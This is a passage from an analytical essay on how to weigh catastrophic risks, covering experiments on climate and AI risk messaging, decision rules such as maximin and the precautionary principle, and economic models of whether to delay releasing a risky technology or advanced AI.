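In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group that read a literary passage. One exercise used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. The most hopeful one gave examples of people solving large problems together.

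Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about climate-friendly eating on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page. The table gives the exercise that did best on each measure, compared with the control group.

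| Outcome | Most effective exercise | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer in time and place | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Doom and gloom | +12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | No exercise beat the control group |

The gloomy message increased sharing the most, but it reduced tree planting. It also lowered support for climate policies among people who doubted climate change or were only moderately convinced of it, though it made even sceptics more willing to share information. A campaign group that counted only shares would therefore judge this message the most effective and miss its negative effects.

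Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the gloomy message may have made planting a few trees seem futile, which is close to what Stoknes would predict. But the letter to a child and an appeal to work together also reduced planting, and neither is a message of doom. The exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. When the researchers adjusted for time in an exploratory analysis, some of the reductions remained, but five other exercises appeared to increase planting. About half of the control group had completed all eight pages, which left limited room for any exercise to increase planting.

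The hopeful examples of successful cooperation didn't increase planting either. But in another climate tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), some approaches did motivate people to act, though feedback on their own carbon footprints, which environmental agencies widely promote, did not.

### Trials of messages about AI

Some critics of AI warnings worry more about distraction than paralysis. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits.

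Headlines about catastrophe raised people's concern about it without reducing their concern about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about existential risk. In a University of Zurich account of the research, Gilardi concluded that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

The experiments are good evidence against distraction in individual readers, but as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they don't show what happens to funding and regulatory attention. A regulator with ten inspectors can't send all ten to two dangers at once, even if people can worry about both. The experiments also measured concern, and people may become more concerned without acting on it.

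In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would make Americans most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 people answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last.

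Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons for the poor result: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. Research on fear appeals only partly supports the first reason. In studies that measured the outcome on the same day, messages containing the word "death" had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for other messages. In studies that measured it more than two weeks later, the effects were 0.35 and 0.46, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The same-day intervals overlapped only slightly, but Tannenbaum and colleagues still treated that gap as no real difference. Requiring no overlap is a strict test, so the gap may be real. If it is, reminders of death may put people off at first without making much difference later.

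The third reason fits the evidence better, since fear appeals change behaviour more reliably when they stress the reader's own risk. Trippenbach and colleagues use the same idea to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved public opinion. Nuclear war was also an existential threat, but millions of people still remembered bombed cities.

The ranking supports concrete warnings over abstract ones, but not hope over fear, because none of the six themes was hopeful. The messages about jobs and children did best when they stressed risk. A forced choice also guarantees that some theme comes last, even if all six would persuade people to sign a petition, and nobody checked whether anyone signed one. With only three messages per theme, a single unpopular one could lower its theme's average, as happened with mental health. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely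 connected their own risk to political action, so even the winning theme might prompt few letters to politicians.

Direct comparisons of hopeful and fearful messages about AI are still rare. In a useful trial, researchers would give randomly chosen groups the same facts about the risks, then describe either a disaster or a future in which people had avoided it. They would also tell half of each group about a specific action to take and the evidence that it helps. They would record donations or letters sent, then contact everyone again after several months. The motives of AI researchers may be quite different from those of the general public, so testing whether hope attracts talented people would require a separate trial, perhaps with two versions of a job advertisement.

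### Persuasive messages can be false

A message's power to motivate people is not evidence that it is true. In a 1974 experiment, one of the fear-appeal studies, Smart and Fejer found that warnings about marijuana did not put people off it, but warnings about a fictional drug had an effect of 1.66 standard deviations on people's intentions, one of the largest in the collection.

Hopeful messages can mislead in the same way. Suppose supporters of the soil bacterium found that pictures of full granaries won more signatures than opponents' pictures of ruined meadows. That would be a good reason to print more pictures of granaries, but not to change the government's estimate of a 5% chance of permanent damage.

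## Decision theory: when the worst case should decide

Even after a government has estimated a danger as carefully as it can, it needs a rule for turning the estimate into a decision. Decision theorists have proposed several rules, and these often lead to different decisions about technologies like the soil bacterium, where the worst outcome is terrible and nobody is sure how likely it is.

### Four rules for one decision

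In a more realistic version of the example, the government can release the bacterium to all farmers, restrict it to a few isolated farms that inspectors watch closely, or ban it. The bacterium may be harmless, staying in the fields; troublesome, spreading to nearby land where crews have to clear it; or destructive, permanently changing wild land if it escapes. The table gives the value of each option in each case, with the status quo at 0.

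| Option | Harmless (75%) | Troublesome (20%) | Destructive (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 120 | 25 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 50 | 20 | −100 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These invented figures are consistent with the earlier ones, since release is still worth 100 on average if the bacterium isn't destructive. Restricting the bacterium would mean smaller harvests, but inspectors would catch an escape early enough to prevent most of the damage.

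An official who maximises expected value gives release a score of

(0.75 × 120) + (0.20 × 25) − (0.05 × 1,000) = 45.

Restricting the bacterium scores 36.5 and banning it scores 0, so the official releases it. An official who follows maximin compares only the lowest figure in each row, and so bans the bacterium.

Minimax regret suits people who worry about how a decision will look in hindsight. An option's regret in a given case is how much worse it does than the best option in that case. If the bacterium is harmless, a ban has a regret of 120, because release would have brought 120. If it is destructive, restricting has a regret of 100 and release a regret of 1,000. The official chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is restricting.

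The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the best and worst outcomes. Hurwicz's rule scores each option as

α × (best outcome) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome),

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses the official's optimism. At 0 the rule is the same as maximin. The table below uses 0.8.

| Rule | Release | Restrict | Ban | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 45 | 36.5 | 0 | Release |
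| Maximin (worst outcome) | −1,000 | −100 | 0 | Ban |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 1,000 | 100 | 120 | Restrict |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.8 | −104 | 20 | 0 | Restrict |

An official using Hurwicz's rule would ban the bacterium if α were below about 0.67 and release it if α were above about 0.93. Officials who disagreed about the release would then be disagreeing about which α to use, and no evidence about bacteria can settle that.

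Minimax regret has a stranger flaw. Adding an option that nobody following the rule would choose can change which of the other options they choose. Suppose a fourth option is worth −150, −150 and +30 in the three cases. Its largest regret is 270, so the official wouldn't choose it. But it raises the best available result in the destructive case to 30, which raises the largest regret for restricting to 130. The ban's largest regret is still 120, so the official now bans the bacterium instead of restricting it.

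Only the expected value calculation uses the probabilities. If nobody knows them, the official could apply the principle of insufficient reason and treat the three cases as equally likely, but the result would depend on how the cases are divided. With three cases, restricting scores −10, so the official would choose the ban. But someone could just as reasonably divide the harmless case in two, one for wet soils and one for dry. With four equally likely cases and no new evidence, restricting scores +5 and becomes the best option. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) calls the principle essentially arbitrary.

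### Rawls's conditions

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Rawls thought maximin suited that choice but called it an unusual rule, suitable only in special circumstances. Sunstein sets out the three conditions that favour it:

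1. The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or has very little confidence in them.
2. The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The rejected options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle. He imagined a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. The extra $50 matters little compared with the risk of being shot, so the second gamble is the sensible choice. Gardiner argued that governments should take precautions against the worst case whenever a decision meets all three conditions, and that climate change and genetically modified crops were reasonable candidates.

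Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, because people can imagine a disaster following from almost anything. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, finds that scholars of the principle all agree on this. For example, some people fear that 5G phone networks cause serious illness. If larger feared harms require less evidence, an enormous imaginary harm could justify banning the networks. Hopster avoids this by requiring a minimum of credible evidence before the size of the harm counts, and the 5G fear doesn't meet that minimum.

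The requirement that outcomes be realistic is hard to reconcile with the condition that their probabilities are unknown. As Sunstein points out, someone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must know something about how likely it is. Gardiner's principle therefore fits cases where people know enough to take a threat seriously but not enough to estimate its probability.

Some arguments about AI let the worst case decide at too low a probability. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI. One of their premises is that experts generally agree the risk is above zero, but that is true of nearly every risk anyone has thought of. Surveys of AI researchers and the arguments behind the estimates are better evidence that the threat is realistic.

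### What a ban gives up

The condition about gains is the hardest for promising technologies to meet. Suppose that a harmless bacterium would end famine across a continent, so that its value in the table rises from 120 to 5,000. An official who follows maximin would still ban it, even at 5 million, because the worst outcomes have not changed. Rawls's condition is meant to rule out maximin in such cases, since nobody can say that ending a famine matters little.

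Whether gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little also depends on who is choosing. People in a rich country with full shops might be content with the minimum, but a farmer whose children are hungry needs more than that. A government that counts everyone's interests will find that few large technologies meet the condition that such gains matter little.

Sunstein makes this objection to Gardiner's principle. Gardiner thought climate change met the condition because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. Sunstein replies that a government trying to eliminate the worst case would raise energy prices enough to cause poverty, and that eliminating the worst cases for AI would forgo extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. If defenders of maximin instead apply it only where precaution costs almost nothing, the rule becomes trivial, because everyone would pay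 $1 to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe.

Small and large precautions should therefore be judged separately. Safety tests that delay an AI model by a few weeks probably meet Rawls's condition, while a permanent ban on AI doesn't, even if the feared catastrophe is the same.

### Harsanyi's objection

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, a 1975 critique of Rawls, the economist Harsanyi argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his example, you live in New York and have a tedious, badly paid job. Someone offers you a far better one in Chicago, but you have to fly there at once. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so under maximin you should stay, no matter how safe flying is or how good the job.

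The example refutes maximin as a general rule. It is weaker against Rawls's restricted version, because you can estimate the probability of a crash from airlines' safety records and you care a great deal about getting the better job. Other economists objected that only people with infinite aversion to risk would choose maximin. Sunstein also rejects this objection, because it assumes that the chooser is ignoring known probabilities, and under Knightian uncertainty there are no probabilities to know.

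Some economists deny that such uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they gave every event a probability, since their choices imply one. Sunstein answers that an observer could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. Still, he thinks complete ignorance is rare in regulation. Officials can usually give at least a range of probabilities, and if all of them are tiny, Harsanyi's objection regains much of its force.

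Maximin also works poorly when there are many hazards. Sunstein imagines a society that faces as many as 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and an equal number of lesser but still very serious hazards, some 90% likely. Removing any one hazard is expensive. If the society spends everything on the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for harms that are almost certain to happen.

### Precaution on both sides

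In the table so far, a ban carries no risk. Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, uses maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle and concludes that people must apply it to inaction as well as action. Suppose a famine worth −1,500 could occur without the bacterium, and planting on a few isolated farms wouldn't produce enough grain to prevent it. The worst outcome of either restricting or banning is now −1,500, while the worst outcome of release is −1,000. An official who follows maximin would then release the bacterium, even though it might do permanent damage.

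Adding one scenario to the list has reversed the decision. Hansson notes that far-fetched scenarios have to be left out, but that it is hard to find a principled way to choose which ones to exclude. Under maximin this choice matters a great deal, because a single included scenario can determine the decision.

The same symmetry is behind the charge that the strong precautionary principle undermines itself. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, and gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit might have been killing more than 100 people a year. Each year, a stricter limit would have cost over $200 million and might have saved as few as six lives. But spending on regulation leaves people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On pessimistic estimates, spending $200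 million could itself cause as many as 30 deaths. Those estimates are disputed, and Sunstein doesn't endorse a particular one, but a consistent worst-case planner would have to consider them.

He suspects that the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook the rest. Loss aversion is one of his explanations, since people see the harm a new drug might do as a loss and the lives it might save as a forgone gain.

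Disasters also have a counterpart in what Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls "miracles", which are extraordinarily high payoffs with a low or unknown probability. If a small chance of ecological collapse deserves attention, so does a small chance of ending hunger. Someone who considers only miracles would follow maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome. Sunstein thinks that can be reasonable when the options have similar worst cases and one has a much better best case. In his example, a technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. A government following maximin would ban it to avoid the loss, which a large country would barely notice.

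### Deciding with a range

Officials who know the range of possible outcomes but not their probabilities can sometimes use breakeven analysis, checking whether an option would be worthwhile even at the unfavourable end of the range. In Sunstein's example, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Its net benefit is at least $50 million, so the government should adopt it. The same method can favour a technology. If its costs are $500 million and its benefits are between $600 million and $500 billion, its net benefit is at least $100 million, and a ban would be a mistake.

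The method fails when the ranges overlap too much. If costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion, the net result could be anywhere from a $900 billion loss to a $900 billion gain.

It works fairly well for the bacterium. Take the ecologists' range of 5% to 20% for the chance of destruction, and suppose the harmless and troublesome cases stay in the same proportion to each other. Restricting is better than a ban if the chance of destruction is below about 30%, and release is better than restricting only if that chance is below about 6%. The range therefore rules out a ban and makes release hard to defend, without anyone having to choose a single probability.

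A government could also rule out any option that might fall below a set minimum, then maximise expected value among the rest. Sunstein cites experiments on dividing goods in which most people preferred the highest average that kept everyone above a decent minimum, and rejected maximising either the average alone or the position of the worst off. If the government refused any option that could lose more than 150, it would exclude release and choose to restrict. It would need a reason for choosing 150, however, and the minimum is useless if every option could fall below it.

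### Losses that nobody can recover from

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make the strongest case for giving catastrophe priority. They apply the principle only to ruin, an irreversible loss such as a gambler losing everything or a species dying out. They accept ordinary cost–benefit analysis for harms that are local and recoverable.

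Part of their argument concerns repetition. If an activity carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each time, the chance of ruin after n times is

1 − (0.9999)ⁿ.

Someone who repeatedly takes a 1-in-10,000 risk of ruin has about a 50% chance of being ruined after 7,000 times and over 99% after 50,000. Each risk looks reasonable on its own, but anyone who keeps taking such risks is almost certain to be ruined. Later gains can make up for ordinary losses but not for ruin, because no more gambles are possible after it.

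Taleb and colleagues also argue from the size of the harm, which they measure by how much it destroys and for how long. They count ruin as infinite harm because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They conclude that society should avoid any real risk of ruin, no matter what it must give up, and they recommend severe limits on genetically modified organisms. They don't apply the same rule to nuclear power because they think its possible harm is more limited and better understood.

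The claim about infinity is the weakest part. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) quotes the philosopher John Broome's objection that we are "a finite species living on a finite planet", so the badness of anything that can happen to us must have a limit. Infinite harms also make it impossible to compare options. Banning the bacterium might conceivably lead to famine, war and human extinction. If the chance of that is above zero, the ban also has an infinite expected loss, and the calculation can no longer rank it above or below release.

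Taleb and colleagues do allow people to treat some risks as practically zero. They point out that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for 3 billion years. That record is reassuring about nature, but it is much weaker evidence about wars between states with nuclear weapons. To dismiss the danger from the ban, a planner would have to judge how probable it is. The planner could then use the same kind of judgment to dismiss some dangers from release.

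The argument from repetition is better, but it applies to a long series of risks that don't shrink. If the first risk were 1 in 10,000 and each later risk were half the one before, the total would never exceed 2 in 10,000. A single decision with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin is very unlikely to cause it, though Taleb and colleagues say we must treat ruin as nearly certain. The arithmetic does support a limit on total risk. A government that approved 100 technologies, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, would accept a total chance of about 1%, and it should decide whether that is acceptable before approving the first.

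They are also right that past safety is poor evidence about ruin, since nobody can observe ruin and then learn from it. Years of growing modified crops without disaster are evidence against harms that would have appeared quickly, but much weaker evidence against rare or slow ones. Worst-case arguments were once made about modified crops and nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now seem badly out of date, and he takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

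### Fat tails

Whether extreme losses should dominate a decision depends partly on how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger. Taleb and colleagues compare weight with wealth. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so one person can't noticeably change the total weight of a crowd, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. Wealth is therefore described as having fat tails, while weight has thin ones. Taleb and colleagues argue that harms have fat tails when they can spread through connected systems, as in pandemics and financial crises.

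Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1, a 1% chance of a loss of 10, a 0.1% chance of a loss of 100, and so on. Each possible loss adds 0.1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as larger losses are included. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a hundred times less likely than the one before, the losses would add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, for a total of only about 0.11. The most likely loss is the same in both cases, and a few decades of records might not be enough to tell which case is true.

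In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman applied this idea to climate change in an influential argument. He showed that scientists' limited data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases can itself make the tail fat. He combined this with a common assumption in economics, that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions the expected loss is infinite, and standard cost–benefit analysis implies that society should give up almost anything to reduce the danger.

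Critics, including the economist William Nordhaus, replied that the result depends on both assumptions. If the worst possible loss has a limit, so does the expected loss. In the example with ever larger losses, a limit of 1 million leaves seven possible losses and an expected loss of 0.7. Raising the limit to 1 billion adds only 0.3. Weitzman's argument therefore doesn't show that society should pay an unlimited amount, but it does show that an analyst who leaves out extreme losses because they are unlikely could miss most of the expected loss. With the limit at 1 million, counting only losses up to 100 would give an expected loss of 0.3 instead of 0.7.

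Benefits can have fat tails as well. Much of a technology's expected value could come from a small chance that it cures most diseases. Sunstein includes fat tails among the circumstances that make maximin attractive, but warns that the case becomes difficult if removing the danger would also mean giving up very large gains.

### Is precaution consistent?

Another dispute is over whether a precautionary rule can be consistent with itself and with other sensible principles. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that none can. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, explains and strengthens his argument. Under Peterson's mild version of the principle, we should prefer the option less likely to cause a catastrophe, provided that the possible catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough.

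Most people who accept such a principle also accept some trade-offs. Stefánsson gives the example of AI research, which most people support for benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses, even though it plausibly adds to the risk of catastrophe. So a small increase in that risk can sometimes be worth accepting for a large enough benefit.

These two ideas conflict if preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose the government thinks that one percentage point of extra risk is large enough for the principle to apply, and a tenth of a point isn't. It compares a safe policy with one that adds a tenth of a point of risk and a great deal of welfare, and judges the riskier policy at least as good. It then compares that policy with one that adds another tenth of a point and more welfare, makes the same judgment,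 and continues for ten steps in all. By transitivity, the tenth policy is at least as good as the safe one. But the tenth policy carries a full percentage point more risk, so under the principle the safe one is better.

The government might instead ignore any catastrophic risk below a threshold, such as 1%. It could then approve ten technologies one at a time, each with an independent 0.5% chance of catastrophe, and face a total chance of nearly 5%. Stefánsson argues that to avoid this, it would have to evaluate every policy it will ever consider at the same time, which nobody can do. Hansson had noticed the same danger in maximin, where a series of cautious decisions may be incautious overall.

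Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel replied with a rule that allows no trade-offs between the probability of catastrophe and other outcomes. Their lexical model gives each option one score based only on the probability of catastrophe and another for the ordinary expected value of everything else. The planner chooses the option with the lower probability of catastrophe and uses the ordinary score only to break ties, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match. The rule satisfies transitivity and all the other standard axioms of expected utility theory except continuity, which requires that a good enough chance of a gain can make up for a small enough chance of a disaster.

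In the 2024 paper, Stefánsson argues that this reply leads to a trilemma. Suppose a government in a pandemic decides that 1,001 patients in intensive care would be a catastrophe but 1,000 would not. Its advisers agree that avoiding a lockdown would lead to at most 1,000, and the economic gain seems worth it. Then an unreliable adviser predicts 1,001. Because there is a small chance that this adviser is right about the one extra patient, no economic gain, however large, can now justify avoiding the lockdown.

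The government could say that the line between a bad outcome and a catastrophe is vague. It might then accept a series of policies, each with one more patient and some more money than the last, because one more patient never turns a tolerable outcome into a catastrophe. After enough steps it reaches a policy that is clearly catastrophic and prefers the one it started with, so its preferences are circular. It can avoid this by declaring that neither option is permissible where the line is unclear, but then it can't choose in those cases.

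Human extinction has a sharper boundary than a number of patients, so it fits the lexical model better. But small probabilities remain a problem. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Stefánsson thinks that the critics were almost certainly wrong, but that their arguments should have raised the estimated risk by a minute amount. Under the lexical rule, that would have been enough to cancel the experiment. Ignoring risks below a threshold only moves the problem to that threshold, since one more critic could push the estimate just above it.

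Stefánsson concedes that the lexical rule may work better in practice than an expected value calculation based on invented numbers. A planner in a hurry may do well to rank options by their danger of catastrophe. This is a reason to use the rule as a shortcut in suitable cases, and to check its results when the options are similarly dangerous.

Some defenders of precaution replied that Peterson's proof assumes too much. They argued that the principle is meant for decisions in which people can't compare all the probabilities, or can't measure a ruined ecosystem and a sum of money on one scale. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the conflict remains without those assumptions. It arises if, in even one pair of options, the option sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe is still acceptable. Peterson's principle forbids choosing that option, so the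 principle and the judgment that the option is acceptable can't both be true.

This result is very general, and a defender of precaution can avoid it only by denying that any such trade-off is ever acceptable. Stefánsson finds that position too implausible to discuss, but the proofs don't refute it. They also have little bearing on cases where nobody can say which option is more dangerous. Mainly, defenders of precaution must now choose between giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe and accepting a milder rule than Peterson's.

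### A rule that depends on how much people know

Stewart describes a milder rule with two steps. The planner first keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one of the probabilities that the evidence allows. The planner then chooses the remaining option whose lowest expected value across those probabilities is highest. For the bacterium, the result depends on how precisely ecologists can estimate the chance that it is destructive.

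| Allowed chance of destruction | Options left after the first step | Lowest expected values | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5% | Release | Release 45 | Release |
| 5% to 20% | Release, restrict | Release −120, restrict +15 | Restrict |
| 5% to 40% | Release, restrict, ban | Release −340, restrict −14, ban 0 | Ban |

When the probability is known exactly, the rule is the same as maximising expected value. When the evidence allows every probability from 0 to 100%, the rule gives the same answer as maximin here. Between those extremes, the government becomes less cautious as ecologists narrow the range. It bans the bacterium only if a ban would be best under some probability that the evidence allows.

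Someone must still decide which probabilities are realistic, and a single alarming estimate can widen the range and change the decision. The rule will also be too pessimistic for some people, because its second step uses only the least favourable estimate. But it explicitly accounts for both the size of the benefits and the lack of knowledge, which maximin alone does not.

Some people favour caution even when they know the probabilities. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes ambiguity aversion (acting as if unknown probabilities were unfavourable) from risk avoidance (giving worse outcomes extra weight). The official who squared probabilities in the earlier example was avoiding risk, and would refuse a release even if the probability were known to be exactly 5%. A planner who is cautious only because of ambiguity aversion should become less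 cautious as the evidence improves. Officials who disagree about a precaution could therefore ask each other whether better estimates would change their minds.

### When to let the worst case decide

In 2020 Sunstein called maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general. In 2024 he was still wary of it as a general rule but defended strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, where waiting to learn more would be imprudent. These positions are compatible because he thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their possible gains are similar, and following the rule doesn't itself cause very large losses.

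The worst case deserves most weight when nobody could recover from it and the harm would spread. The reason to focus on it is even stronger when credible evidence supports the threat but the range of plausible probabilities is wide. A precaution that sacrifices little is then easy to justify, and someone using expected value will often agree, just as they would accept a smoke detector's false alarms to avoid missing a fire.

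Several things count against a worst-case rule even when the possible harm is terrible. The precaution may carry a comparable danger, or forgo benefits that many people badly need. There may be too many possible catastrophes to afford preventing them all. If people could notice the harm early and reverse it, a trial on a few farms may be better than a ban. If experts have good probability estimates, a planner should have a reason for ignoring them. Ignorance alone does not justify the rule, since people who know nothing about the chance of disaster may know just as little about the chance of a huge benefit.

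A worst-case argument can therefore support some AI precautions and not others. It supports testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, or protecting its weights from theft, because the benefits lost are small compared with the possible harm. A permanent worldwide ban would give up far more. It might still be right, but its supporters would need to show that catastrophe is likely enough, and safer ways of developing AI poor enough, to justify the loss. The case for a temporary pause also depends on how much people would learn during it.

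## Economic models of delay and irreversible harm

A government that can't decide whether to release the bacterium could wait until it knows more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed when waiting is worthwhile in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using choices such as whether to dam a wild valley. A government that waits can still build the dam later, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher showed that this is a reason to hold back if the government expects to learn more, even if it cares only about expected value. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value".

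### What waiting is worth

One economic model of delay has two periods. In the first, a planner either acts irreversibly or waits. New information then arrives, and only a planner who waited can still use it to decide whether to act.

Take the simplest figures for the bacterium, a 95% chance of +100 and a 5% chance of −1,000. Suppose that 10 of the 100 comes from harvests in the first two years, and that a two-year trial would reveal for certain whether the bacterium is destructive. Releasing it now is worth 45, as before. A government that waits loses the first 10 but releases the bacterium only if it is safe, so waiting is worth

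0.95 × 90 = 85.5.

The government gives up 9.5 in expected harvests and avoids 50 in expected damage.

Without the trial, the government would learn nothing by waiting two years. Releasing the bacterium then would be worth 85.5 − 50 = 35.5, less than the 45 from releasing it now, so the whole advantage of waiting comes from the information the trial provides. Even an imperfect trial can make waiting the better choice. If it never misidentifies a safe bacterium as destructive, it needs to detect a destructive one only about 19% of the time.

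Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about an action's effects arrives whether or not anyone acts. That isn't always true of new technologies. If a bacterium spreads only in open fields, ten years of tests in a sealed greenhouse may reveal nothing about its spread. Researchers could learn about it only through a small outdoor release, which could itself cause the harm they want to avoid.

### When a restriction is hard to lift

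The example also assumes that the government will lift the restriction once the trial succeeds. But it might never do so, perhaps because rival farmers have come to depend on the ban. Waiting for the perfect trial is still better than immediate release unless the chance of a permanent ban is above 47%. With a trial that catches only 60% of destructive bacteria, that threshold falls to 31%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause in AI development could go wrong. A brief moratorium might become a permanent ban. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If computer chips kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be sudden and more dangerous than steady progress. A pause that came too early might also make people less willing to pause when it mattered.

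Some proposals apply option value to restriction itself by preserving the option to slow AI development without using it yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on a 2026 letter from AI company staff, argues that companies and governments must prepare to slow development before they need to. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparations that would be cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appeared, such as technology for verifying international agreements. These preparations preserve a choice, provided that governments don't misuse the new powers.

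### A breakeven rule

A planner considering a delay has to compare a fall in risk with the benefits lost while waiting. Let p be the probability that launching an AI system today causes a catastrophe, and d the amount by which a delay would reduce that probability. Let V be the value of a successful launch, f the share of V that the delay would destroy, and 0 the value of a catastrophe. The expected values are

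- launching now: (1 − p) × V
- launching later: (1 − p + d) × (1 − f) × V.

The delay is worthwhile if the second is larger, which means

d > (1 − p) × f ÷ (1 − f).

If the risk today is 20% and waiting would destroy 1% of the benefits, the risk must fall by about 0.8 percentage points, to 19.2%.

The size of the benefit, V, has dropped out of the formula, so it doesn't affect whether to delay. A larger benefit means more is lost by waiting, but also more is lost in a catastrophe, which would destroy the benefit. The formula therefore doesn't support the argument, often made by enthusiasts, that AI's benefits are too large to postpone. The timing depends on the share of the benefit that waiting destroys. If that share is larger than the original risk, a delay can't be worthwhile, even if it makes the technology perfectly safe.

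The rule leaves out the value of ordinary life during the wait, which is small if the benefits are enormous. It also treats d as known, but most disagreement about pausing AI is about d.

### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom's paper on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, considers only the interests of people who already exist. Some critics compare building such a system to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure ageing.

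In the simplest version, humanity either launches now or never does. People have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. The startling figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing.

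A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting for better safety research. Bostrom's later models include this option, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for many combinations of assumptions. In the table, safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above and adds one more.

| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
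|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years of life worth gradually less | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The discount rate can reverse the answer. Suppose the risk is 50% and safety research achieves nothing. If all years count equally, people should launch at once, because half of 1,400 years is much more than the ordinary life expectancy of 40. With a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Half of 33 is less than 18, so they should never launch.

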